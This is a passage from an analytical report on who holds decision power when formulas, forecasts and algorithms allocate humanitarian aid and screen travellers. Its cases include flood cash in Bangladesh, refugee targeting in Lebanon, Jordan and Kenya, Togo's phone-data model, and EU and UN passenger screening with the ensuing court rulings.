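| 11 | The forecast water level, five days ahead, passed 0.85 metres above the official danger level. This committed WFP to paying. |
| 14 | More than half of the recipients got their cash. |
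| 17 | The predicted peak at the gauging station. |
| 30 | The last recipients got their cash. |

WFP paid 23,434 households 4,500 taka each (about $53), enough for roughly two weeks of food. Cash from the same fund had arrived 100 days after the peak of the previous severe flood, in 2019.

The trigger determined when to pay, but people still had to decide quickly whom to pay. WFP used existing lists of poor families to target 40,000 households and reached 38,000 of them by phone. To save time, it had signed up only one of the country's 16 mobile payment companies. As a result, households that qualified under both the flood forecast and the poverty lists got nothing if their account with that company was inactive, blocked or wrongly recorded, even if they had a working account with another.

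This exclusion gave Pople and colleagues a comparison group. Ten to 12 weeks after the payments, they surveyed 6,803 households selected for the cash and 2,235 that had missed out. Children had eaten three meals the day before in 80 percent of the households without cash, and the cash raised this share by 4 percentage points. Life satisfaction rose by about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale, from a very low 2.0. Families with cash were more likely to move their livestock to safety. In a smaller survey in December, 29 percent of households without the cash recalled an adult going a whole day without food during the flood. The cash reduced this share by 18 percentage points.

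The households that got the cash were not chosen at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and those who got it were slightly better educated. The comparison is also between early cash and no cash, so it can't show that early cash is better than the same cash later.

### Does early money do more good than late money?

Humphrey and Kurtz (2026) point out in *Early Aid, Livelihood Protection, or Both?* that research has been moving on to that comparison. In the most direct test, *Fast Action for Floods*, Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh to get cash either within days of a flood or later, about six weeks after the peak in Nepal and a month after it in Bangladesh. Both groups got the same flood warning and, within each country, the same amount of money.

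While the later group was still waiting to be paid, early recipients were 4.2 percentage points more likely to have an acceptable diet. They also reported less depression and more satisfaction with life. These differences disappeared once both groups had been paid. Early payment therefore had a real but modest benefit, giving recipients some better weeks with no loss afterwards. The researchers found no effect on larger investments.

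The trial leaves out the main risk of a trigger, which is that a wrong forecast sends money to dry villages or misses flooded ones. Aid that comes later can go to the places that flooded, but in the trial WFP chose the recipients in both groups before the flood. Christian and colleagues say they did not test this difference. Several of them work for WFP or the World Bank, which have a stake in the method.

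Anticipatory action is growing quickly. In 2025, agencies activated anticipatory action plans 146 times in 54 countries and released almost $120 million, according to Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026). The number of active plans rose from 154 to 262 in a year. The 9.6 million people in the title include some who received only a warning, according to Anticipation Hub's *Notes for Tables A1, A2 and A3*. *Anticipatory Action* (2025), by OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office, estimates a net benefit of 30 percent over a traditional response in southern Africa's 2023–24 drought. This is weaker evidence than the trial because OCHA helps to run these programmes and makes the estimate in a call to expand them.

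The sums involved in anticipatory action are still small. IDA's formula-based system accounts for about $19 billion a year, roughly 160 times the total for anticipatory action in that count.

### The case for binding oneself in advance

When people fixed the exponent of 3, the second country, the 120-day maize and the 0.85 metres in advance, they gave up some of their power to respond to individual cases. World Bank officials had no authority to release the Ebola insurance money, no matter how many people died in DR Congo. The African insurer could amend Malawi's policy, but only after months of argument.

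Donors may adopt a trigger precisely because it takes away their power to decide after a disaster. Disaster aid usually depends on appeals made afterwards, and Poole, of the Centre for Disaster Protection, describes such aid as often late, inadequate and open to political influence. Donors may wait until they are certain, or favour an ally over another flooded country. If they agree on a threshold before anyone knows who will need the money, they protect the decision from these temptations. The recipient can also plan, because it knows how high the river must rise before the money is released.

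This only works if the promise is hard to reopen. In November 2016 Germany, one of the African insurer's main funders, insisted that Malawi must not set a precedent for negotiating payouts when a policy's conditions had not been met. The argument is serious, though it sounds harsh towards a country short of food. If governments can reopen a policy because it failed to pay, insurers can ask to do the same when they have paid too much.

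The argument that triggers release money faster is weaker than it looks. The two flood studies show that early money helps, but neither compared a trigger with an official who had the money ready and was free to release it. An official might also be early if the funds and the plan were in place. For Ebola, the people in charge of the cash window were faster than the trigger. A trigger probably helps most when the alternative is a new round of fundraising.

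Political bargaining also moves to the design stage, where fewer people are watching. States negotiate over the exponents and caps in IDA's formula. Critics of the pandemic bonds thought the conditions favoured investors over the countries in need, GlobalCapital reported. *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response*, which includes a case study of the facility, notes that there are no established standards for designing such triggers.

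Any threshold is a trade-off between false alarms and missed disasters. A false alarm in Bangladesh would still have given cash to very poor families, so it would not have been a total waste. A missed disaster leaves people hungry after they or their government have been told that help is arranged. This suggests setting thresholds low. But with insurance, a low threshold means more frequent payouts and a higher premium, so someone has to decide how much risk to leave with the people affected.

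Those people had little say in Malawi. The rural communities that Reeves interviewed knew nothing about the policy. Their government complained on their behalf, but they had no forum of their own where the designers had to explain themselves. This hurt accuracy as well as accountability, because the farmers knew which maize they were planting.

IDA's formula is easier to challenge than a drought insurance policy, at least for governments. They can see their ratings, recompute the result and press for different rules within three years. A drought insurance policy lasts one season, and a mistake in it may be discovered only after the harvest has failed.

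Deciding in advance seems riskier when more assumptions separate the measurement from the harm. In Bangladesh, the forecast was for the height of the river that was about to flood people's homes. In Malawi, the satellites measured the rain correctly, but the model still had to estimate the maize harvest from the rain, hunger from the harvest, and a sum of money from the hunger.

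## Who decides when a model selects the people who receive aid?

A drought model estimates the needs of a whole region. Choosing individual households is harder, because aid agencies rarely know what each family earns or spends. Many therefore use a proxy means test, the survey-based equation introduced earlier, to predict each family's spending. They then rank the families by predicted spending and set a cut-off, often at the point where the money runs out.

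### How a cut-off leaves out families in need

Suppose an agency wants to help every family that spends less than $90 per person a month. Its sample survey produces this equation:

predicted spending per person = 100 − 10 × (family size) + 15 × (rooms) + 4 × (years of schooling of the family's head)

The agency applies it to six families. The table also shows what they really spend, which the agency doesn't know.

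| Family | Size | Rooms | Schooling | Predicted | Actual | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 2 | $63 | $60 | Aid |
| B | 5 | 2 | 5 | $100 | $70 | No aid, although poor |
| C | 5 | 1 | 3 | $77 | $110 | Aid, although not poor |
| D | 3 | 2 | 10 | $140 | $150 | No aid |
| E | 7 | 2 | 4 | $76 | $80 | Aid |
| F | 6 | 2 | 4 | $86 | $75 | Aid |

Four of the families (A, B, E and F) are poor, and the agency misses one of them, so its exclusion error is 25 percent. One of the four recipients is not poor, so the inclusion error is also 25 percent. Perhaps the father in family B can't work because he hurt his back last month, but the equation has no term for such an injury.

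Now suppose a donor pulls out and the agency can pay only two families. Using the same equation, it picks the two families with the lowest scores, A and E, and misses half of the poor families. With perfect information it would have picked A and B. So B is left out because of the equation, but F is left out because of the budget.

### Scoring Syrian refugees in Lebanon

The UN refugee agency (UNHCR) and WFP have used a formula of this kind since 2016 to choose which Syrian refugees in Lebanon receive aid. Altındağ, O’Connell and colleagues (2020), three of whom worked for UNHCR, describe in *Targeting humanitarian aid using administrative data* how they built and tested a version for aid worth more than $380 million a year.

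Researchers built a formula to predict household spending, using spending data from a survey of 4,364 households and predictors from UNHCR's own records, which include age, schooling, disability and former occupation but not possessions. The poverty line was $87 per person a month. The formula missed 26.7 percent of the households below the line, and 30.9 percent of the households it selected were above it. Interviewers then visited 521 other households without knowing their scores. Both error rates in this group were 29 to 30 percent, close to what the researchers had estimated from earlier tests for the same districts.

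Visiting every family to ask about housing and possessions would have lowered each error rate by only about 2 percentage points. Altındağ and colleagues estimate that the visits would have cost about $5 million, enough to add more than 2,300 families to the programme. The better data would have prevented the wrongful exclusion of roughly the same number of families.

The formula removed field staff from the selection. Altındağ and colleagues acknowledge that it ended face-to-face contact in selection and that field staff were sceptical, though somewhat less so after they had visited families and checked the predictions. In the 2021–22 round, neither refugees nor field staff could alter a score, and only the researchers and a few UN staff could see the scores, according to *Geographic poverty targeting in social protection programs* (Altındağ, O'Connell and Achour, 2024). This protects the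 list from favouritism and staff from pressure, but it also means that an officer who knows about a father's back injury can do little with that knowledge.

People still made important choices in designing the system. For example, the modellers set the weights on current aid to zero by hand, because otherwise a family could have lost its aid for spending more while receiving it.

A much bigger choice was how to divide the budget among Lebanon's 26 districts. In 2021–22 the agencies randomly assigned refugee households to four groups with equal budgets. They divided each group's budget among the districts using a different measure of poverty: low spending, food insecurity, poor diet, or deprivation across several needs. The formula then ranked households within each district as usual. The district of Zahle got 15.6 percent of the money when the measure was low spending but 4.9 percent when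 it was food insecurity.

For about 35 percent of households, the amount of aid depended on which measure the agencies used. Altındağ and colleagues found no significant difference in average poverty between the groups afterwards. However, among the households whose aid depended on the measure, allocating aid by food insecurity instead of low spending raised the chance of having a child out of school by 9 percentage points. More accurate predictions could not have settled which measure to use, because the disagreement was about what the aid was for.

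### Jordan's ranking of the poor

Jordan launched Takaful, a cash programme for poor families, in 2019 with World Bank support. A government body, the National Aid Fund, runs it and pays families roughly $56 to $192 a month, according to the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice at New York University. The programme first screens out families that do not meet basic conditions. An algorithm then ranks the rest by economic vulnerability to determine who gets the money.

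In its 2023 report *Automated Neglect*, Human Rights Watch concluded that the ranking deprives people of their right to social security. It based this on interviews with applicants, recipients, officials and activists, and on World Bank documents. The Associated Press' *Rights group* (2023) cites owners of modest businesses as an example of needy people the programme leaves out. Owning a business is a reasonable sign of wealth on average, but a particular shop may earn almost nothing. Human Rights Watch also objected to the ranking itself, saying it "pits one household against another" (The Intercept, 2023).

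Interviews like these can show how a formula fails people, but not how often. Human Rights Watch reports that the World Bank has acknowledged problems with poverty targeting and is financing technology that it believes will make targeting more accurate and efficient. In *Jordan* (2023), Human Rights Watch instead calls on Jordan and the Bank to phase out targeting based purely on income and socio-economic status and move toward universal social protection.

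A more accurate model would help the shopkeeper only if it had data on what the shop earns, and it would not satisfy people who object to any ranking of poor families. Universal payments would avoid the ranking, but they would cost far more unless each family got much less. The choice between a better model and universal payments is a policy decision that a family can't settle by appealing its own score to the National Aid Fund.

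### Phone records in Togo

Togo's Novissi programme gave emergency cash during the COVID-19 pandemic. The government first paid people around the capital, then wanted to reach 100 of the poorest of the country's 397 cantons (small administrative areas), according to *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022). The government and the charity GiveDirectly together paid hundreds of thousands of people between November 2020 and August 2021.

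Applicants for cash aid in Togo answered a short survey by phone, and a model used their call records and other phone data to predict how much they consumed. Those who qualified received five monthly payments, starting immediately after they registered (Aiken et al., 2021, *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo*). This left officials little or no time to review each case. The government and a charity decided which areas to cover and what the model should predict, but the decision about each individual was close to automated.

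In a 2022 *Nature* paper, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues compared the phone-based method with the simpler option of paying everyone in the poorest places. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of the field, reports that phone data reduced exclusion errors by 4 to 21 percent relative to geographic methods. If a geographic method missed 50 poor people, the phone model would have missed about 40 to 48.

The review also reports how well each method separates the poor from the rest. Given one poor person and one who is not poor, both chosen at random, the phone model would rank them in the right order 70 percent of the time. Ranking them by prefecture, which is larger than a canton, would be right 64 percent of the time, ranking by canton 59 percent, and tossing a coin 50 percent.

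The phone model was an improvement, but it still made many mistakes. A full social registry, with data on every household, would have done better, but Togo did not have one. Applicants also needed a SIM card, so a poor person who could not buy or borrow one could not apply. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022), a study of an anti-poverty programme in Afghanistan, has the same limit. It found phone data nearly as accurate as data on assets or consumption, but only for finding the very poorest among households that owned phones.

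### Do officials or village committees choose better?

The Lebanese formula has an exclusion error of 27 percent, but the alternatives are also inaccurate. Altındağ and colleagues cite a 2004 World Bank review of programmes in developing countries. The programmes used all kinds of selection methods, and a quarter of them directed aid to the poor less well than handing it out at random would have. The Lebanese formula performed about as well as the typical programme in that review.

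They also cite research from Indonesia and elsewhere in which communities selected recipients no more accurately than a proxy means test, although people may have been happier with the outcome. Satisfaction matters if people are to live with the decision, but it is weak evidence of accuracy because people judge a method partly by what they get from it. In the Lebanese experiment, 69 percent of families who got the smaller amount of aid were dissatisfied with the selection. An extra million Lebanese pounds a month, about $66, lowered that share by 41 percentage points.

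Another option is a simpler rule. Altındağ and colleagues cite research in which simple demographic surveys did as well, or nearly as well, as full proxy means tests in nine African countries. If the loss of accuracy is that small, there is a strong case for a rule such as "families with three or more children under five". A mother can check whether it applies to her, and a field officer can explain it in one sentence.

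### Sorting refugees in Kenya as the money ran out

Aid cuts tend to make a formula's mistakes more common as well as more harmful. It is fairly easy to tell whether a family is in the poorer half of a population, but much harder to tell whether it is in the poorest 5 percent. The error rates for Lebanon come from a programme aimed at about 55 percent of refugees. Altındağ and colleagues missed a larger proportion of the target group when they tried smaller shares.

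WFP had given every refugee in Kenya's Kakuma camp the same ration. In 2025, its funding fell by 35 percent. According to WFP's *Kenya Annual Country Report 2025*, it cut rations in Kenya's camps from 60 percent of a basic food basket in January to 32 percent in June and July, the lowest ever in that operation. It also suspended cash payments in June.

In August the agencies replaced equal rations with four categories of need. WFP, UNHCR and Kenya's Department of Refugee Services had developed the system, and the department led the rollout. WFP and UNHCR refined the categories with data from the government's social registry. Rations changed as follows, as a share of the basic food basket:

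| Category | July 2025 | August 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: highly vulnerable | 32% | 40% | 60% |
| 2: limited means | 32% | 20% | 40% |
| 3: partly self-reliant | 32% | 0 | 20% |

Category 4 also got nothing in August. The first two categories covered 69 percent of refugees in the country's main camps, according to WFP's *Kenya Country Brief* (2025). Sharing the same food equally would have given everyone between 14 and 28 percent of the basket (0.69 × 20 and 0.69 × 40). The most vulnerable gained from the sorting, but nearly a third of refugees lost their entire ration so that others could have slightly larger ones, which were still inadequate.

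Madison Bakewell, Vittorio Bruni and Olivier Sterck interviewed people in Kakuma, and none supported the new system. One single mother said, "Let everyone get the same, even if it's just a spoonful." Their article, republished by allAfrica, argues that wrongly cutting off a family that has nothing else does enormous harm, while giving food to a family that could manage without it does little, because virtually everyone in Kakuma is poor and families share with neighbours.

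This is a good argument against cutting anyone off completely. The article also reports widespread misclassification, but that claim is harder to assess because it relies on refugees' accounts of their own cases. Many of them may be right, but the Lebanese survey found that people who get less aid are more likely to call the selection inaccurate.

A demonstration in the nearby Kalobeyei settlement turned violent on 28 July, shortly before the first sorted distribution. Police killed at least two people in protests over the new system, according to Bakewell and colleagues. WFP temporarily suspended distributions and blamed the tensions during the rollout on misinformation, political interference and uncertainty about the cuts.

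The agencies set up a joint appeals channel and received more than 12,000 complaints. Some succeeded, since WFP planned an extra distribution in September for households that had moved to a higher category, but others were still waiting. A refugee who documented life in Kakuma told the Daily Nation that many people were in the wrong category and that nobody had made any corrections.

A change in the rules helped far more people at once. In October WFP started paying $4 a month to everyone in category 3, and by December new donations had allowed it to raise rations for the first two categories. But refugees who wanted a different rule had to find the right body to ask. Dawan Africa's *Dadaab* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the governor of Garissa, the county with the Dadaab camps, asked UNHCR to review the reduced food aid. UNHCR shared responsibility for the system with WFP and the governor's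 own national government.

### What an appeal can change

Appeals can change many results. UNHCR and WFP's *Technical Brief on UNHCR-WFP Joint Appeals Processes for Targeted Assistance* (2024) gives figures for two countries, but only for households the agencies had not already put in the most vulnerable category.

| | Households that appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of all these households that moved up |
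|---|---|---|---|
| Mauritania, 2022 | 41% | 60% | 25% |
| Rwanda, 2021 | 16% | 71% | 11% |

These high success rates suggest that the first lists contained many errors. Most of the errors that appeals correct are in the data. For example, if a family's record leaves out a disabled child, staff can add the child and the family may qualify.

Appealing is much harder when a family's record is correct but the criteria don't cover its problem. UNHCR and WFP suggest that staff could visit such families and assess needs that the criteria leave out. The agencies' joint targeting team knew of no joint operation that had done this as part of an appeal. The widow at number 1,640, whose son had sent money from elsewhere, might therefore find nothing to correct in her household record.

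The officer who hears an appeal usually can't grant it either. The brief advises that both agencies should approve any change to a family's category before the family gets more aid. It also recommends setting money aside for successful appeals, because otherwise a family can win an appeal and still not get the extra aid.

In Lebanon, about a quarter of some 300,000 refugee households filed an appeal in 2021. The agencies applied further criteria to choose which of these households to include, but according to the brief, they didn't check that the households' records were up to date. In 2023, 13,500 families, 5 percent of all those assisted, got aid through appeals, according to UNHCR and WFP's *Joint Cash Assistance Operation for Basic Needs*. Unless far fewer people appealed in 2023 than in 2021, most of the 2023 appeals failed.

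For the round from June to August 2026, UNHCR and WFP dropped the appeals process. WFP's *2026 Targeting Cycle* (2026) tells refugees that the agencies selected families partly by a mathematical formula and spent the whole available budget on the first list. It gives the short round and the lack of money as the reasons for having no appeals. The decision is defensible, since holding money back for appeals would have left fewer families on the first list. But it created a three-month accountability gap, because a family could report a birth or a disability to UNHCR but had no standard way to make the agencies reconsider its exclusion.

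### Does the policy matter more than the algorithm?

Luis Frota, who works on social protection at the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, argues in *Social Protection Rights in the Age of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) that the effect of automation depends mainly on the policy behind it. Algorithms can help a government reach people it has missed if it treats claimants as people with rights, but they spread its bias more widely if it treats claimants as risks.

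The evidence from Lebanon partly supports this. Switching between three closely related statistical methods changed the error rates by at most half a percentage point, while changing the measure of poverty affected the aid of about 35 percent of households. This comparison is imperfect, because two methods can have the same error rate and still pick different families. In Kenya, too, the harm came mainly from the size of the budget and the decision to give some categories nothing, and even a perfect model would have had to leave nearly a third of refugees without food.

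The choice of algorithm can also be a policy choice. In Lebanon, a more complex model missed 23.1 percent of poor households, down from 26.7 percent with a simpler model, but 39.1 percent of the households it selected were above the poverty line, up from 30.9 percent. Someone has to decide whether that trade-off is worthwhile, and it is easy to mistake the decision for a technical one and leave it to the modellers.

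Frota also thinks the type of algorithm matters for appeals. Analysts can recalculate a proxy means test from its published weights, although most households would find the calculation too complex to challenge. Colombia kept the weights of its poverty score secret, so people there could not even try. Frota argues that with machine learning there may be no readable rule to publish. Togo's phone model was more accurate than the geographic options, but this is a serious drawback, because a rejected applicant could hardly have shown that the model had analysed her phone calls incorrectly.

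The data and the people around the algorithm matter too. Frota describes a Serbian welfare registry that cut off an estimated 22,000 to 27,000 people, often because of outdated or misclassified data. In some cases it counted cars that their owners had long since sold for scrap, and in one it treated a donation for a funeral as income. The same reform limited social workers' freedom to visit families, though a visit would probably have been enough to establish that a car was gone.

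## Who decides when travellers and suspects are screened automatically?

A traveller flagged by software may know only that an officer is asking questions. Governments screen air passengers with two kinds of data. Advance passenger information comes from the passport, while passenger name records come from the booking and can include the route, contact details and means of payment.

### A duty to collect the data

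Every UN member state has a legal duty to collect both. It comes from the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2396 (2017)*, which responded to people who had joined Islamic State and similar groups abroad and were going home or moving on. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind all member states. It decided that they must:

- make airlines hand over advance passenger information
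- develop the capability to collect and analyse passenger name records
- develop watch lists or databases of known and suspected terrorists, to use in screening travellers
- collect biometric data, such as fingerprints and photographs, to identify terrorists.

The United States welcomed the change because "all countries, not just a few" would now use passenger data, according to the record of the UN Security Council meeting *Threats to international peace and security caused by terrorist acts* (2017).

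The resolution requires governments to collect the data but lets them decide who counts as a suspect. The UN has no agreed definition of terrorism, so each government applies its own when it draws up a watch list. The Council also encouraged governments to share their lists, so a border officer can get a match on a name that another country supplied without knowing why it was listed. The officer still has the authority to let the traveller through but lacks the knowledge needed to disagree with the list.

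### The UN's own screening software

In May 2019 the UN launched a programme to help governments meet these duties. The UN's *Countering Terrorist Travel Programme* lists help with legislation, operations, dealings with airlines, and technology, including software called goTravel. The Netherlands donated the system goTravel is based on, and Interpol, the international police organisation, links goTravel to its databases of known terrorists and serious criminals. A national passenger information unit runs the software and acts on the matches, while the UN Secretariat maintains and improves it.

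The programme works with more than 85 states. According to UNOCT, the UN's counter-terrorism office, seven countries use the software in live operation and 21 are at various stages of testing it. Updates and support are free for the first two years.

Mongolia is one of the seven. Its parliament passed a law on passenger data in January 2023, the government opened the passenger information unit that December, and goTravel became fully operational in January 2025. HSToday's *Mongolia Uses UN Passenger Data System to Identify Smuggling* describes how the system is also used to find smugglers and drug traffickers. This use falls within the programme's stated aims, which include other serious crime, but it goes well beyond finding terrorists, the purpose for which the Security Council created the duty.

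goTravel doesn't appear to use AI at present. Just Security's *Will the Next U.N. Counterterrorism Strategy Hold States Accountable*, published in March 2026, reports that the UN has indicated it may add AI in the next generation of the software. The article's authors work for Privacy International and Statewatch, two groups that campaign against surveillance. They object that the programme has no human rights oversight mechanism and relies on each country's own system of redress. The UN's special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism made a similar complaint in 2023. Biometric Update quotes her warning that the UN was giving "immensely powerful tools" to states that might misuse them, without evidence of enough prior vetting.

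The UN says it designed the programme in line with human rights principles, and it trains national staff in privacy protection. Azerbaijan shows why critics find this insufficient. The UN gave the country legal advice and helped open its passenger information centre in 2022. According to Just Security, Amnesty International later reported that the government had imprisoned 300 political activists, including at least 25 journalists. goTravel was not live there and did not directly facilitate the arrests. The stronger criticism is that the UN helped build a screening system for a government likely to use one against its opponents, and that the UN had no procedure for withdrawing its help.

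People on the UN's al-Qaida sanctions list can ask an independent ombudsperson to review their case, but states need not offer anything similar for their national watch lists. States had a chance to tighten the rules in 2026, when the General Assembly reviewed the UN's counter-terrorism strategy. Just Security's *After a Failed U.N. Counterterrorism Strategy Review* (2026) recounts that they proposed edits to nearly all of its 180 paragraphs and then failed to agree. The Assembly voted to readopt the old text without two paragraphs on COVID-19, and the United States, Israel and Argentina voted against. According to ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre, an American draft would have cut language on privacy and surveillance while keeping, and in places expanding, the provisions on AI, biometrics and watch lists. The next review is due in 2029, so the UN could add AI to goTravel before states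 agree on new conditions for it.

### When five matches out of six are wrong

The EU adopted its own directive on passenger name records in 2016. A Belgian human rights group challenged the Belgian law implementing it, and the case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), the court upheld the directive, but only on a strict reading that limits what national units may do.

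Under the directive, software first compares every passenger's record with databases, or with criteria that the national unit has set in advance. The European Commission, quoted in Verfassungsblog (2023), describes these criteria as abstract profiles based on past and current investigations. If the software finds a match, an officer reviews it individually and decides whether to send the passenger's data to the police or another authority.

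In 2018 and 2019, the individual review found that the software had been wrong about at least five of every six people it identified. This sounds like terrible software, but even an accurate system will produce such a figure when the people it is looking for are rare. Suppose that 1,000,000 passengers include 100 genuine suspects. The software catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 0.05 percent of everyone else:

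- correct hits: 90
- wrong hits: 0.0005 × 999,900 ≈ 500
- share of hits that are wrong: 500 ÷ 590 ≈ 85 percent

The software in this example correctly clears 99.95 percent of innocent passengers, but about five in six of its hits are still wrong. Making it more sensitive would catch some of the ten suspects it missed, but would probably also flag many more innocent people.

The officers rejected most of the software's hits, so they can't have been approving its output automatically. We don't know how many wrong hits they let through or how many correct ones they rejected. The CJEU accepted that screening had already helped to identify dangerous passengers, but held that the system's suitability essentially depends on the officers' review working properly.

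The Court therefore set conditions for both stages:

- The unit may compare passengers only with databases of people or objects that authorities are seeking or have under alert.
- It may not use self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or their weights, without human intervention or review.
- The criteria must take account of evidence in a passenger's favour as well as evidence against, and the unit must review them regularly.
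- Criteria must not discriminate by race, religion, political opinion or certain other characteristics, even indirectly through neutral wording.
- Officers need clear, objective standards for reviewing hits, and must keep records of their reviews.
- The police and other authorities must give the officer's conclusion preference over the software's.

The ban on self-learning systems follows from the reliance on human review. An officer can check whether a passenger is the person on a list or fits a written profile. But if nobody can tell why a self-learning program produced a hit, the officer has little to check and the passenger has little to contest in court.

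The authorities need not tell passengers the exact criteria while handling their case, but passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work, so that they can decide whether to sue. If a passenger sues, the court is a forum in Bovens's sense, because the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria, and so must the passenger unless state security is at stake.

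The EU Court of Justice requires the databases themselves to be non-discriminatory. In *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court*, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, doubts that any police database can meet this condition. If police investigate one community more heavily, more of its members will end up under alert. The software can then match every name correctly and still reproduce the bias, and an officer who only checks identities won't notice it.

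The ruling also stops EU states from using this system to improve border controls or combat illegal immigration. It has no force in Mongolia or in most of the other countries the UN assists.

### ETIAS, a fully specified system that has not started

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) is a planned check on people who can visit Europe without a visa. Citizens of 59 countries will need an authorisation for short stays in 30 European countries, according to the Government of the Netherlands. The authorisation will cost €20 and last up to three years. The 2018 EU regulation that created ETIAS sets out who or what acts at each step.

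| Step | Who or what acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The traveller | Gives identity, passport, address, education and occupation, and answers questions about convictions, stays in conflict zones and orders to leave a country |
| Database check | Software | Compares the application with EU police and migration records, Interpol data and a watch list |
| Screening rules | Software | Compares the applicant's profile with risk indicators |
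| No hit | Software | Issues the authorisation |
| Hit | A central unit at Frontex, the EU's border agency | Checks that the hit is genuine, for example that it isn't someone else with the same name |
| Confirmed hit | A national unit | Assesses the application and grants or refuses it |

The software can therefore approve an application by itself, but only a person can refuse one. The regulation forbids the national unit to refuse anyone automatically because of a risk indicator, and a refused applicant can appeal in the country that made the decision. This is sensible because a wrong refusal does more harm to the applicant than a wrong approval. But officers never see the applications that the software wrongly approves, so the people in charge depend on the software to avoid those mistakes.

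The screening rules are the most contentious part. The regulation itself calls them an "algorithm enabling profiling", as Van Den Meerssche (2021) notes in *Virtual Borders*. The indicators can combine age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation. For example, if many young men from a certain city had overstayed, an indicator might single out men aged 20 to 29 who live there and have only primary education. A 25-year-old who fits that description would then get a manual review because others had overstayed, even if he had never broken a rule.

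People set the indicators, and they must consult a board on fundamental rights. The regulation bars indicators based solely on age or sex, and any that reveal characteristics such as race or religion. However, the indicators draw partly on statistics about past refusals. If one group gets more reviews and therefore more refusals, it could look riskier when people next revise the indicators.

None of this has been tried on real applicants yet. In December 2025 eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's large border databases, still expected ETIAS to launch by the end of 2026. Its management board discussed the date in June 2026, and by August the official website no longer gave one. The Commission told Which?, a British consumer organisation, that it had not set a new date. Jetsetter Guide's *ETIAS Stays Offline as EU Holds Back Launch Date* (2026) reports that the EU has promised several months'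 notice, which makes a launch before the end of 2026 very unlikely.

For at least six months after ETIAS launches, border guards will still admit travellers who have no authorisation but meet the other conditions, according to IDPC (2026). A further grace period of at least six months will follow, with narrower exceptions. So ETIAS has no error rate to compare with the five in six for passenger records, and nobody knows how often a national unit will disagree with a hit.

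### Can discrimination law see the groups that a model creates?

Van Den Meerssche, a legal scholar, argues that the usual safeguards miss a new kind of inequality. Traditional profiling picks out a trait, such as nationality, that someone believes is a sign of danger. A learning system searches for combinations of data that tend to occur together, and updates these combinations as new data arrive. He calls the result "associative inequality", because people are treated worse because of how their data relate to other people's.

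Suppose a model flags passengers as more likely to be smugglers if they book within two days of departure, connect through a particular airport and carry one bag. A month later, it stops using the number of bags and starts using the type of payment card. The people it flags don't share a religion or an ethnic background, and they don't know that they belong to a group.

Discrimination law protects people on the basis of identifiable characteristics, so these passengers may have no claim under it. They also can't easily find each other to protest. A Frontex data analyst told Van Den Meerssche that profiling would be impossible with such tools: "These systems are in a sense blind to those features." Van Den Meerssche treats this blindness as the problem, although an official might well offer it as reassurance. He is also doubtful about human review, because an officer who receives only a risk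 score has no independent standard to judge it by.

Van Den Meerssche's evidence comes mainly from two EU-funded pilot projects, iBorderCtrl and Tresspass. iBorderCtrl combined facial recognition, palm scans and an analysis of facial movements that was supposed to detect lies, and turned the results into a risk score. One of its designers admitted that she could not explain how the lie detector's many neural networks worked together, and he extends the point to risk scoring. Tresspass promised to replace "old and outdated" rules with a strategy based on risk.

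These are the developers' descriptions of what they hoped to build, so we can learn little from them about how border agencies screen people now. goTravel appears to have no AI, and the ETIAS regulation provides for written indicators rather than shifting ones. But the ambition to use AI went beyond the pilots. In a 2020 strategy for the Commission, which Van Den Meerssche cites, the consultancy Deloitte proposed training an AI model on the first six months of ETIAS data. It also suggested using AI to choose the risk indicators and adapt them over time.

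The passenger-data ruling came a year after his paper and addresses much of his argument. The judges shared his worry about opaque systems and barred those that rewrite their own criteria. They also required officers to have reasonable grounds to suspect the individual before passing on a hit. This requirement helps the late-booking passengers, even though they belong to no protected group, because a correlation alone would not justify sending their data to the police.

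Indirect discrimination is also a broader test than Van Den Meerssche acknowledges. It depends on a rule's effect, so the criteria need not include religion or ethnicity. If the rule about late bookings and a connecting airport mostly caught members of one ethnic minority, they could challenge it without showing that anyone intended this.

The ruling still leaves two large gaps. First, the Court barred systems that can change their criteria without human intervention or review, but its wording arguably permits a unit to train a model, have an official approve it, and keep it fixed until the next approval. The Court's concern about decisions that nobody can explain would apply just as much to such a model. Second, the ruling interprets one directive, and ETIAS has a separate legal basis. Verfassungsblog argues that the judgment contains many standards relevant to future security laws, but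 a court would have to decide how far they apply beyond that directive.

The second gap is practical, because someone has to notice when a neutral rule affects one group more harshly. EU data protection officers can inspect the criteria and databases, so they can compare many cases, which no single passenger can do. But the directive forbids processing passenger records that reveal ethnicity or religion. An inspector testing the rule about late bookings would therefore probably need a separate survey of the people it had flagged.

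Officers' judgement needs the same scrutiny. *Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication*, a study of the ruling, finds that the Court treated manual review as a possible source of discrimination too. An officer who dismisses hits on business travellers more readily than hits on students could bring back a bias that the written criteria had avoided.

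## Does an official who reviews an algorithm's output still decide?

In 2018 and 2019, European officers who reviewed hits from automated passenger screening rejected at least five out of six. Polish job centre clerks also had the final say over a computer's output, but according to early figures they changed fewer than one result in 100. The officers clearly made a difference to what happened to passengers, but it is much less clear that the clerks made one for job-seekers.

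When people worry about losing control to algorithms, international institutions assure them that officials keep the power to decide. UN rules also call for human oversight. How much this assurance means depends on how reviewers use that power.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, draft laws, official guidance, and manuals and court rulings on American risk scores. He found three approaches to human oversight.

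| What the policy requires | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine may not make an important decision alone | 20 | EU data protection law | A clerk who approves everything satisfies the rule |
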